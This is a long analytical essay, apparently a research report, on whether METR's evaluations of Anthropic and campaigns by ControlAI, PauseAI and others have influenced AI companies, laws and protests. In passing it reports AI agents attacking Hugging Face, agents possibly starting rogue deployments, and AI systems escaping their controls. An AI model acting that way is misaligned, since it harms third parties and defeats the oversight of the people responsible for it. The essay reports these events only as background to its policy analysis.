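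### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the gain, as METR guessed, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

The timing fits, since the speed-up began around when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

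Other evidence is weaker or suggests other causes. In informal polls on Slack, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no consensus. METR also believed causes other than AI had played a large role in late 2025.

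METR found no convincing sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months. It wasn't sure of this, because its view had changed several times as it learned more.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's full report was about 100 pages long before Anthropic's redactions. A table in the public version lists the subjects METR could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on this. The result would have helped outsiders judge whether safety work was keeping up.

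### Anthropic's reply and its threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, replied on the day METR published its assessment. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

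That argument is somewhat persuasive, because a rival could copy whatever is speeding Anthropic up. But it would not justify hiding the evidence from a government that could keep it secret. Mowshowitz therefore endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for it.

On 10 November, five days after the assessment, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Under its policy, the threshold is met if the company either observes a large enough speed-up or expects one. Anthropic said it based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The decision therefore rested partly on the pace it had already reached, although the company distinguished this from what it had observed from its current models.

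By giving this reason, Anthropic accepted that the threshold applied, but it did not concede that it had already crossed the threshold in the summer, which METR thought was possible. Ajeya Cotra of METR was firmer than her colleagues were in their review. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

METR may well have influenced the decision. After METR published the figure of 1.97, Anthropic would have found it awkward to keep telling the public that the speed-up was below two. But McCandlish had already promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to correct a statement that might mislead investors. Anthropic might have made the same announcement without METR, perhaps later or in vaguer terms.

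It is also unclear what the announcement will change. Anthropic had promised stronger security by this point, intended to stop even the world's best-resourced hackers. When Rodriguez wrote about the filing, the company had said only that it was evaluating the implications. Its plan for this threshold calls for better protection but does not require it to stop training more capable models.

### Laws and bills

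Evaluators have influenced legislation more through ideas and advice than through any test result. Companies that follow the European Union's code of practice write down their danger thresholds and safeguards, much as they do under the responsible scaling policies that METR helped develop. METR also provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, which oversees the rules. Evaluators plausibly shaped the code, but companies, academics and campaigners also helped draft it, and nobody has established how much each group contributed.

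The law behind the code provides powers that evaluators could not negotiate for themselves. Under Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model, and it can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one, so an outside finding could lead to a model's removal from the European market. Alfour was asking for this kind of power. There is no public example of the Commission using it.

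Illinois's audit law, SB 315, also builds on evaluators' work. From 2028, auditors will check companies' safety frameworks, which are another product of the policies that METR promoted. METR and similar groups may also have made compulsory audits look practical. But OpenAI supported the law, so it is hard to know how much legislators needed evaluators' input.

Evaluation organisations can quickly lose their influence on government when the president changes, however good their advice. Between 2023 and 2025, METR answered five US federal requests for comment, including one on a proposal to make developers report on their most advanced models and computing clusters. President Biden had ordered work on those reporting rules, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

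Evaluators gained another hearing in Washington after the Hugging Face attack, which gave senators a reason to listen. Painter's written testimony of 30 September also covered similar problems across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, besides the Sanders and Casar proposal for a ban. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each of the three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law.

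- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

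The MONITOR Act comes closest to the rule for new medicines, because the company would have to wait for permission. A bill that Anthropic had circulated privately would have put the burden of proof on the government, which could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Few evaluations could provide such proof, particularly if the company had redacted the evidence.

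Evaluation is most clearly relevant to the SAFE AI Act, since METR's work inside Anthropic shows that outsiders can study a company's internal data without halting its business. The limit on capability growth would depend even more on evaluators, but METR's experience suggests that it would be hard to enforce. If equally reasonable methods give speed-up estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times, a company could dispute almost any finding that it had broken the limit.

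### Amodei's call and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI was now the main driver of progress. In the same essay he proposed embedded evaluators and named METR as a suitable one.

The Indian Express describes the essay as a response to the year's hacking incidents. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (also called xAI) supported a voluntary slowdown. President Trump and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, opposed it.

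The White House accord that followed adopted only the part about evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as the companies that agreed to independent evaluations. Trump and Nvidia accepted these evaluations even though they had rejected a slowdown. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down.

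Critics of evaluation work suspect that it gives companies an easy alternative to restraint, and Anthropic's October share filing supports that suspicion. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic would host evaluators whether or not other companies did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He adds that Anthropic's core business plan was to have AI improve itself, and that the company said it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

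But the accord probably didn't prevent a slowdown. Trump opposed a slowdown anyway, and the companies that supported one wanted it to cover their rivals too. Without evaluators to invite in, there would most likely have been a weaker accord or none.

The order of events suggests that the hacking incidents did the most to start the debate. In May, METR warned that agents inside four companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but no company publicly slowed down in response. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A pause in some of OpenAI's development, a call for an industry-wide slowdown and a Senate hearing followed within three months. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out in November, too late to have caused any of these.

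The incidents don't fully explain the response, though. The evaluators' influence is clearer in the choice of remedy than in the decision to act. The idea that companies should give outsiders employee-level access doesn't follow from an accident alone, and Amodei could name an organisation ready to do the job. The evaluators' earlier warnings may also have helped people recognise the attack as part of a pattern.

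The effect of public pressure is harder to determine. AI company employees had signed their petition that summer, and protesters had marched on the companies' offices. Amodei's essay addressed mounting concern about runaway AI, but the attack itself had caused much of that concern. If a company acts after an accident that has frightened its staff and the public, the accident and the pressure can't be counted as separate causes.

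### Why the effect of evaluations is hard to establish

The counterfactual effect of evaluations is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without them. Suppose an evaluator finds ten serious faults and the company fixes them all. If the company's own staff would have found and fixed eight of them in time, the evaluator made a difference to two. The public would see ten findings and ten repairs whether or not the staff would have caught any of the faults themselves.

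Companies often test for the same dangers themselves, which makes it harder to tell whether an outside evaluation changed a decision. Secrecy can also hide successes. If a company dropped a training method after a private warning, it would have little reason to tell anyone, and the evaluator might not be allowed to. A company might also take more care because it expects an outside check, and the evaluator would then have no finding to cite as evidence of its influence.

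Companies also choose when to invite evaluators. McCandlish said that Anthropic began the work with METR because it expected further acceleration. The same internal data may therefore have led Anthropic to invite METR, Amodei to call for a slowdown, and the company to conclude later that it had met its threshold. In that case, METR's assessment would look like the cause of the November announcement even if it had changed very little.

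The influence of evaluations on governments is no easier to study. Governments have passed few laws on frontier AI, and campaigners, companies, accidents and elections influenced those laws at the same time as evaluators did. Legislators can also cite a test result to support a vote they had already decided on.

A company could provide better evidence by recording its plans for a model before reading an outsider's report, then publishing those plans with its final decision. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide similar evidence about changes to documents, because they show which arguments changed while an outsider was checking them. There is no comparable public record for a decision to train or release a model.

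## Have protests and lobbying changed what companies and governments do?

Campaigners find it as hard as evaluators do to prove what they caused, but more of their work is public. Parliaments publish speeches, amendments and votes, and journalists count marchers. Lobbyists have put bills in front of legislators and, in the United States, helped to pass one law and defeat one proposal. Decisions that a company or government made because of a protest are much harder to find.

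### ControlAI's results in Britain

ControlAI started writing to British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no contacts among them. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026). By 5 May, 125 British politicians had signed its campaign statement. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures.

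*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still put the number at "more than 125" at the end of July. Recruitment may have slowed, or ControlAI may not have updated its public figure.

Most of the lawmakers' signatures came from briefings, which took about two meetings per signature. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature.

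ControlAI also takes credit for two debates in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). Three weeks later another speaker recalled the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos before scientists could keep embryos alive that long. Few legislatures had discussed superintelligence in these terms before, but a Lords debate does not oblige ministers to act.

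### How ControlAI compares with other campaigns

lgonza (2026) and a co-author tried to find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot. They chose eight other British campaigns that differed in method, size and subject, then compared how many supporters each had recruited, how quickly and with how many staff. Four of the eight are close enough to ControlAI for a rough comparison of yearly rates.

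| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of UK legislatures | 16 months | 94 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | about 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | about 5.5 years | 45 |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against net-zero policies | about 50 MPs | about 3 years | 17 |

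The authors concluded that ControlAI's recruitment was among the fastest they had found, and that few campaigns had so small a staff. About three of its staff worked on the British parliament, and they had to explain an unfamiliar danger, whereas most of the other campaigns dealt with issues that politicians already knew well.

The comparison favours ControlAI in some ways, because the People's Pledge counted only MPs. ControlAI recruited fewer than 50 MPs in 16 months, or about 35 a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. It is also unclear whether ControlAI recruited the most supporters per employee. It recruited about 31 a year for each person working on parliament, while Zero Hour recruited between 22 and 45, depending on whether it had one or two such staff. However, Zero Hour also had 75,000 registered supporters putting pressure on their representatives.

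The paper also rates ControlAI's request as demanding. That rating seems too high for a statement asking the government to keep a promise it had already made.

Two members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that some ControlAI staff founded, wrote the study and gave ControlAI the chance to comment on their draft. They disclose this obvious conflict of interest and don't say that anyone commissioned the study. Much of the data came from ControlAI. They acknowledge that they couldn't separate the method from ControlAI's skill in using it, or tell how many lawmakers would have reached the same view anyway. All eight comparators were well-known and fairly successful, so the study can't show how often campaigns of this kind fail.

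The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. Both campaigns combined support in parliament with public pressure. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask. ControlAI has not yet shown that briefings can produce a law without public pressure.

ControlAI also has little contact with ministers, who control the government's agenda. Between late 2024 and late 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings with AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI, according to the study. Ministers have good reasons to meet an industry they are trying to attract, so the count doesn't prove undue influence. But most of the lawmakers ControlAI briefs are backbenchers and peers, who can't change policy unless ministers agree or a great many colleagues rebel.

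### The shutdown amendment and the superintelligence bill

In March 2026 eleven MPs proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The Labour MP Alex Sobel had drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help. According to the text in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), it would have let ministers order data centres, or AI systems running in them, to be shut down in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. It would have required operators to install the necessary equipment and hold regular exercises, and the government to report every six months on possible causes of such an emergency, including "superintelligent AI".

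MPs debated the bill on 16 June and voted down three amendments. They did not vote on the shutdown clause, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the bill passed without it. ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed similar powers in the Lords in September. He is on ControlAI's published list of supporters.

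The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or develop the same system elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument against relying on a British switch to stop a superintelligence built in California, but it is less convincing for an attack run from a British data centre, which a minister could interrupt.

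On 8 September Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill that ControlAI had drafted. It would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in Britain, restrict some of the work leading up to it and require the government to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. The government said a ban wasn't the right approach but that it was exploring narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

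The government followed with some narrower proposals in October. One amendment was meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that a proposed clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

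PauseAI's British branch had been lobbying for something similar to the first measure months before ministers proposed it. The branch wanted the AI Security Institute to be told about cyberattacks that used AI in new ways. Under one of the amendments before MPs in June, the institute would have received technical information about such incidents within 72 hours.

Campaigners can't claim much more than that, because other events could also explain the government's actions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between June and October, and Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* links that attack to amendments that would give the AI Security Institute legal powers. Andy Burnham also became prime minister during the summer and gave AI a minister who attends cabinet. He later called for urgent regulation after an AI-enabled attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

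### A concession from Google?

The most plausible case of a company giving way to campaigners in Britain involved an evaluation. Google DeepMind did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter in which more than 60 politicians accused the company of breaking its safety commitments. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro.

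Google faced an embarrassing complaint and then did what the letter's signatories wanted. But it may have planned to provide access anyway, and the institute was presumably asking for it too. The campaigners had asked for something Google could easily do and had already promised. If the letter worked, people campaigning for a pause helped government evaluators do their job.

Some of the MPs who signed later spoke in a Commons debate on AI safety that PauseAI UK had proposed. The group drafted some of the speeches, and the MP who opened the debate thanked two of its members for their help, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

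### California's two bills

Campaigners won an AI safety law in California on their second attempt, after giving up many of their original demands. In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. Its official sponsors (outside groups that help draft and promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth-led group Encode. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

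The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener used their report to shape a new bill, SB 53.

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. A violation can cost a company up to $1 million. Encode and the Economic Security group sponsored this bill too, with the Secure AI Project.

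These groups can claim more credit than most campaigners, because they helped to write both bills and kept lobbying after the veto. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no expert group and no SB 53, at least not in 2025. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to have their models audited or to be able to shut them down, and it doesn't create the liability for serious harm that SB 1047 would have. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, after giving SB 1047 only lukewarm support. Companies opposed the weaker bill less, so its passage is little evidence of whether campaigners could win a law that the industry feared.

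A failed demand may still be useful later. California dropped compulsory audits, but Illinois made them law in 2026. The main sponsors of the California bills wanted safety rules rather than a halt, so their success is better evidence for lobbying in general than for lobbying for a ban.

### The defeat of the federal moratorium

SB 53 would have been of little use if Congress had stopped California from enforcing it. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

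Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that lobbies for AI safeguards, campaigned against the moratorium. So did child safety organisations, musicians, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Many of them cared about children, artists' rights or the powers of the states and had no particular view on superintelligence.

The victory was harder than it looks from the margin. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had made a deal with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter, to shorten it to five years, but she abandoned the deal because she thought it left children and artists unprotected. The moratorium's supporters no longer had the votes to keep it, and nearly all of them, including Cruz, voted to remove it. AI safety groups can claim some credit for this result, but they would probably have lost without allies who had other concerns.

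The victory was also incomplete. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Frazier (2025), in *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act*, urged Congress to go further and stop states from basing AI regulation on a very small chance of disaster. Illinois still passed its audit law in July 2026.

### The proposed American ban

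The campaigners' largest demand has reached Congress, but the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence was still in committee in both chambers in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The bill's pause on AI development would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, and individuals who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The House bill defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human abilities in most fields, or that can destroy or disempower humanity. The first part of this definition is narrower than Sanders's summary, which included systems that only match people.

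Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Campaigners had spent years trying to win acceptance for a ban, and ControlAI says it is working with legislators in several countries on similar laws. But Sanders's office justified the bill by citing incidents in which AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had escaped their controls, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). Both the campaigning and the incidents may have been necessary for the bill to be introduced.

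In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari then asked her party to put the pause, the ban and tighter regulation at the top of its agenda. Trump could still veto the bill, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him.

### The size of the protests

Protests against AI started very small but are growing. About 20 people came to PauseAI's London protest in May 2024 (ReadWrite, *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold*, 2024). A few dozen attended another in the summer of 2025. Transformer estimated that the London march in February 2026 had about 300 people at its peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. In July more than 200 marched in San Francisco.

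Reports differ on the size of the latest PauseAI march in London, on 21 November. ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) reported roughly 1,000 people, but Yeni Şafak reported only "hundreds". Two weeks later, on 5 December, hundreds of people joined a Pull the Plug march in central London, which more than 30 organisations supported, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026). The marchers called for regulation and a pause in building data centres. The march's backers included Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK, according to News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), so its size is weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

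PauseAI UK estimates that attendance at its protests doubles about every seven months. Attendance has grown faster than that since February if 1,000 people marched in November, but has taken about a year to double if the true figure was 500. PauseAI UK hopes for a march of a million people that would force the prime minister to open negotiations on a pause. If attendance doubled every seven months from 1,000, it would reach a million in late 2032, later than many campaigners expect superintelligence to arrive.

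PauseAI's organisers think an accident could suddenly bring in far more people, so they don't expect to rely on steady growth. Recent sign-ups give this view some support. Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug* reports that the number of new volunteers doubled to about 100 a week after the attack on Hugging Face, then reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

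### Have companies given in to protesters?

No AI company has publicly said that it changed a decision because of a march. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of StopAI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind to promise publicly that it would stop releasing more powerful models if its rivals did too. Neither company agreed to the strikers' demands at the time.

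A year later, Anthropic and DeepMind both supported an industry-wide slowdown. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for, and protesters may have made the idea more familiar to company staff. But the companies changed their position within two months of the attack on Hugging Face, so the hunger strikes probably had a minor influence at most.

The QuitGPT boycott of ChatGPT may have had a more direct effect. In late February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified work, replacing Anthropic. Many users deleted ChatGPT, and some OpenAI employees objected. Within days OpenAI admitted it had rushed the deal, and it added wording against the domestic surveillance of Americans. QuitGPT can reasonably claim part of the credit, although nobody can separate its effect from the anger of staff and users who had never heard of it.

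The concession was about how a customer could use AI, and OpenAI did not slow its research. The boycott helped another frontier AI company grow, because many people who left ChatGPT switched to Claude, which rose to the top of Apple's US download chart.

Pull the Plug tries to embarrass companies in person. The group has about 300 members and an anonymous funder who works in the AI industry. Some members unfurled a banner at a London dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, and another climbed on a chair at an AI conference and gave a speech that received 153,000 likes on Instagram. These actions attract attention with few resources, but there is no sign yet that a company has changed its plans in response.

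Research on other movements suggests that ordinary marches can matter. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (2013), by Madestam and colleagues, studied the Tea Party, a conservative movement that held rallies across the United States on 15 April 2009. It compared places where rain kept people at home with otherwise similar places that stayed dry. In the dry places, the movement became stronger, Republicans won more votes the next year and members of Congress voted more conservatively. But the Tea Party had hundreds of rallies on one day and a major party ready to adopt its demands, while a few hundred people protesting against AI in London have neither.

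### Does disruptive protest help moderate groups?

StopAI blocks doorways and Pull the Plug interrupts dinners, while PauseAI keeps to legal protest. Social scientists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank. A radical flank could make moderate groups look reasonable by comparison or make the public dislike the whole movement.

In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments in which people read or watched accounts of protests. Extreme actions, such as blocking a highway or damaging property, made people identify less with the protesters and support their movement less, even when they already sympathised with the cause.

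*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people on the animal rights and climate movements. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, whose agenda and tactics varied in how radical they were. When the other group used radical tactics, participants saw the moderate group as less radical and supported it more. A radical agenda with ordinary tactics did not have this effect.

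In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for several days. *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,415 people before and after the protest. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil were also more likely to have become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. Because everyone could see the news, the study had no unexposed group for comparison, so something else that week may have contributed to the rise.

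These findings apply only partly to AI. Friends of the Earth was already well known, but few people have heard of PauseAI, so the public may not think of it as a moderate alternative. Most people had also heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas StopAI's blockades have received much less coverage. A disruptive AI protest might therefore reduce sympathy for the movement without increasing support for its moderate groups.

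The experiments also give some reason to doubt that demanding a ban will make licensing or compulsory evaluations look moderate. ControlAI and MIRI pursue a radical agenda through very conventional tactics, a combination that didn't help moderates in the study. But politicians may react differently from online volunteers, because they bargain over demands and need compromises they can vote for.

Greater sympathy for a moderate group doesn't necessarily change the law either. Just Stop Oil ended its campaign of disruption in 2025, saying that its original demand, no new oil and gas licences, had become government policy. The Labour Party had adopted that policy before it won the 2024 election, and many quieter groups had also lobbied for it. Meanwhile, Parliament had given the police new powers against disruptive protest, and courts had sentenced several of the activists to years in prison.

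### Violence and the campaigns' response

Violence by opponents of AI is rare, but it has affected how companies treat activists. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from a man who had been involved with StopAI. The group said it had cut ties with him and had warned the police. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home.

PauseAI and StopAI condemned that attack, and PauseAI's leaders had ruled out violence long before it. One of them said in 2024 that she doubted she was the kind of person to lead a movement "that isn't completely legal". Such statements help separate the campaigns from an attacker, though a campaign that anyone can join has little control over who acts in its name. People who believe that a company may kill everyone could decide that legal methods are too slow, so organisers have a particular duty to clearly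 reject that conclusion.

No one has reliably measured how the attack on Altman's home affected public opinion about AI. Evidence from other movements suggests that violence can seriously damage a movement's cause. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved towards the Democrats by 1.6% to 2.5% in presidential elections. Using rainfall to help isolate cause and effect, he estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's election.

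Those protests were far larger than any against AI so far, and race shaped how white voters saw them, so the numbers don't apply to AI protests. A lone attacker is also easier to disown than a riot. The general risk still applies, because after an attack reporters and politicians talk about public order, and campaigners have to spend their time explaining that they aren't dangerous.

### Public opinion

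Polls already showed large majorities for slower or safer AI development before the marches of 2026. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of Americans preferred to keep rules on safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. The survey was conducted for the Special Competitive Studies Project, which had little reason to want that result because it wants the United States to stay ahead in AI.

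Support for a ban depends more on the wording. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60% of British adults favoured a law against developing AI smarter than humans. In an October 2025 poll for the Future of Life Institute, 64% of Americans said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or should not be developed until it is proven safe. The 64% therefore includes people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions. Both sponsors campaign against superintelligence, and neither asked respondents to weigh a ban against the possibility that China would continue developing it.

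The attack on Hugging Face has probably increased these majorities, but protesters can't take credit for opinions that people held before most of the protests. The campaigns mainly struggle to get people who already agree with them to care enough to change their vote.

Voters act when AI affects their own town. Landes (2026) reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 data-centre measures were on local ballots in the United States in November 2026, and roughly 33 restrictive ones passed. These votes could make computing power for AI slower and more expensive to build, which no march has done. But the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. A company that pays for its own power and builds somewhere quieter could satisfy many of them and keep training larger models.

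## Where one more researcher would make the most difference

An organisation can do a lot of good and still gain little from one more employee, because it may already have enough people or could easily hire someone just as able. A researcher with offers from METR and ControlAI therefore has to ask what would change if they joined each one. That depends on what the organisation lacks and what the researcher does well.

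### Money and staff

Evaluation organisations have far more money than the groups that campaign for a pause. METR announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026, more than 100 times what PauseAI says it spent in its first three years.

| Organisation | Money | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months | Foundations and individuals |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | Taxpayers |
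| Apollo Research | A first investment round, led by 50Y | Investors, customers and some philanthropy |
| ControlAI | Seeking $50 million a year | Donors |
| PauseAI | Less than $600,000 from 2023 to mid-2026 | Donors |

In November 2025, METR said it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, or about $15 million in total. Donors have since committed nearly five times that total, although they may be paying it over several years.

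ControlAI's finances are harder to judge. It had fewer than 15 staff in 2025, according to Miotti and colleagues. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026) lists donations of €110,001 to €120,000 for February to December 2025, nearly all from one donor. That would not have paid two of the policy advisers it was advertising for in London. The entry gives a Washington address, so it probably covers only part of the organisation.

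PauseAI warned in mid-2026 that its money would run out in October, and that it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year and had no confirmed funding after June. PauseAI still held a march in London in November, but a job at PauseAI is less secure than one at METR.

Some advocacy is well funded. Public First Action, which backs American candidates who favour AI regulation, says it has raised $80 million, more than METR did (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic has given the group $20 million. *'Protect what's human'* (Combs, 2026) describes an $8 million advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, which cost about 13 times as much as everything PauseAI had done. But both campaigns call for regulation and oversight, and the groups that organise people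 to demand a pause have much less money.

An extra engineer may add more at METR, while PauseAI may gain more from an extra donation than from another volunteer. Even before the attack on Hugging Face, about 200 people were applying to volunteer for PauseAI each month, and it said they were arriving faster than it could take them in. It wanted money to pay organisers who could train them. METR is in nearly the opposite position. Its advertisement for a research job, *Member of Technical Staff*, offers $286,000 to $503,000 a year. At the middle of that range, $71 million would pay one person's salary for 180 years.

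### Would somebody else do the job?

If METR could otherwise hire a runner-up who is 90% as good, the person who takes the job adds only a tenth of what they achieve there, plus whatever good the runner-up does elsewhere. If METR would otherwise leave the post empty, the person adds everything they achieve there.

The evidence on which of these is more common is mixed. Beth Barnes worries that too few people can do evaluation work. But the *Progress Report* (2026) from METR says that strong interest from candidates helped METR hire researchers from leading PhD programmes, an experienced chief operating officer and the founder of another nonprofit. People at the start of their careers face fierce competition. Someone who helped run a research fellowship in AI safety wrote in 2025 that such programmes received thousands of applications for fewer than 30 places each, but thought far fewer people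 applied for jobs such as managing research or political advocacy. Because those jobs are also open to people without technical training, readers asked for figures, but got none.

Hiring can also take people away from other useful work. Someone who recruits for METR said that only two or three of its employees had been working full-time on technical AI safety just before they joined. A critic recognised about half the names on the staff list as people who had been doing or seeking safety work for four to eight years. Both could be right, since someone can do or seek safety work for years without having a full-time job in it. If these people would otherwise have worked on other safety projects, as the critic believes, METR's hiring partly moved talent from those projects rather than adding to the field. A campaign that recruits an alignment researcher has the same problem.

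### Evidence that advocacy is neglected

The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours thinks too few people consider advocacy. Its *AI safety advocacy* explains that the field has historically attracted analytical people who drift towards research, and that advocates have no established training route like the fellowships for researchers. It also cites a survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy as the area with the fewest resources relative to its importance.

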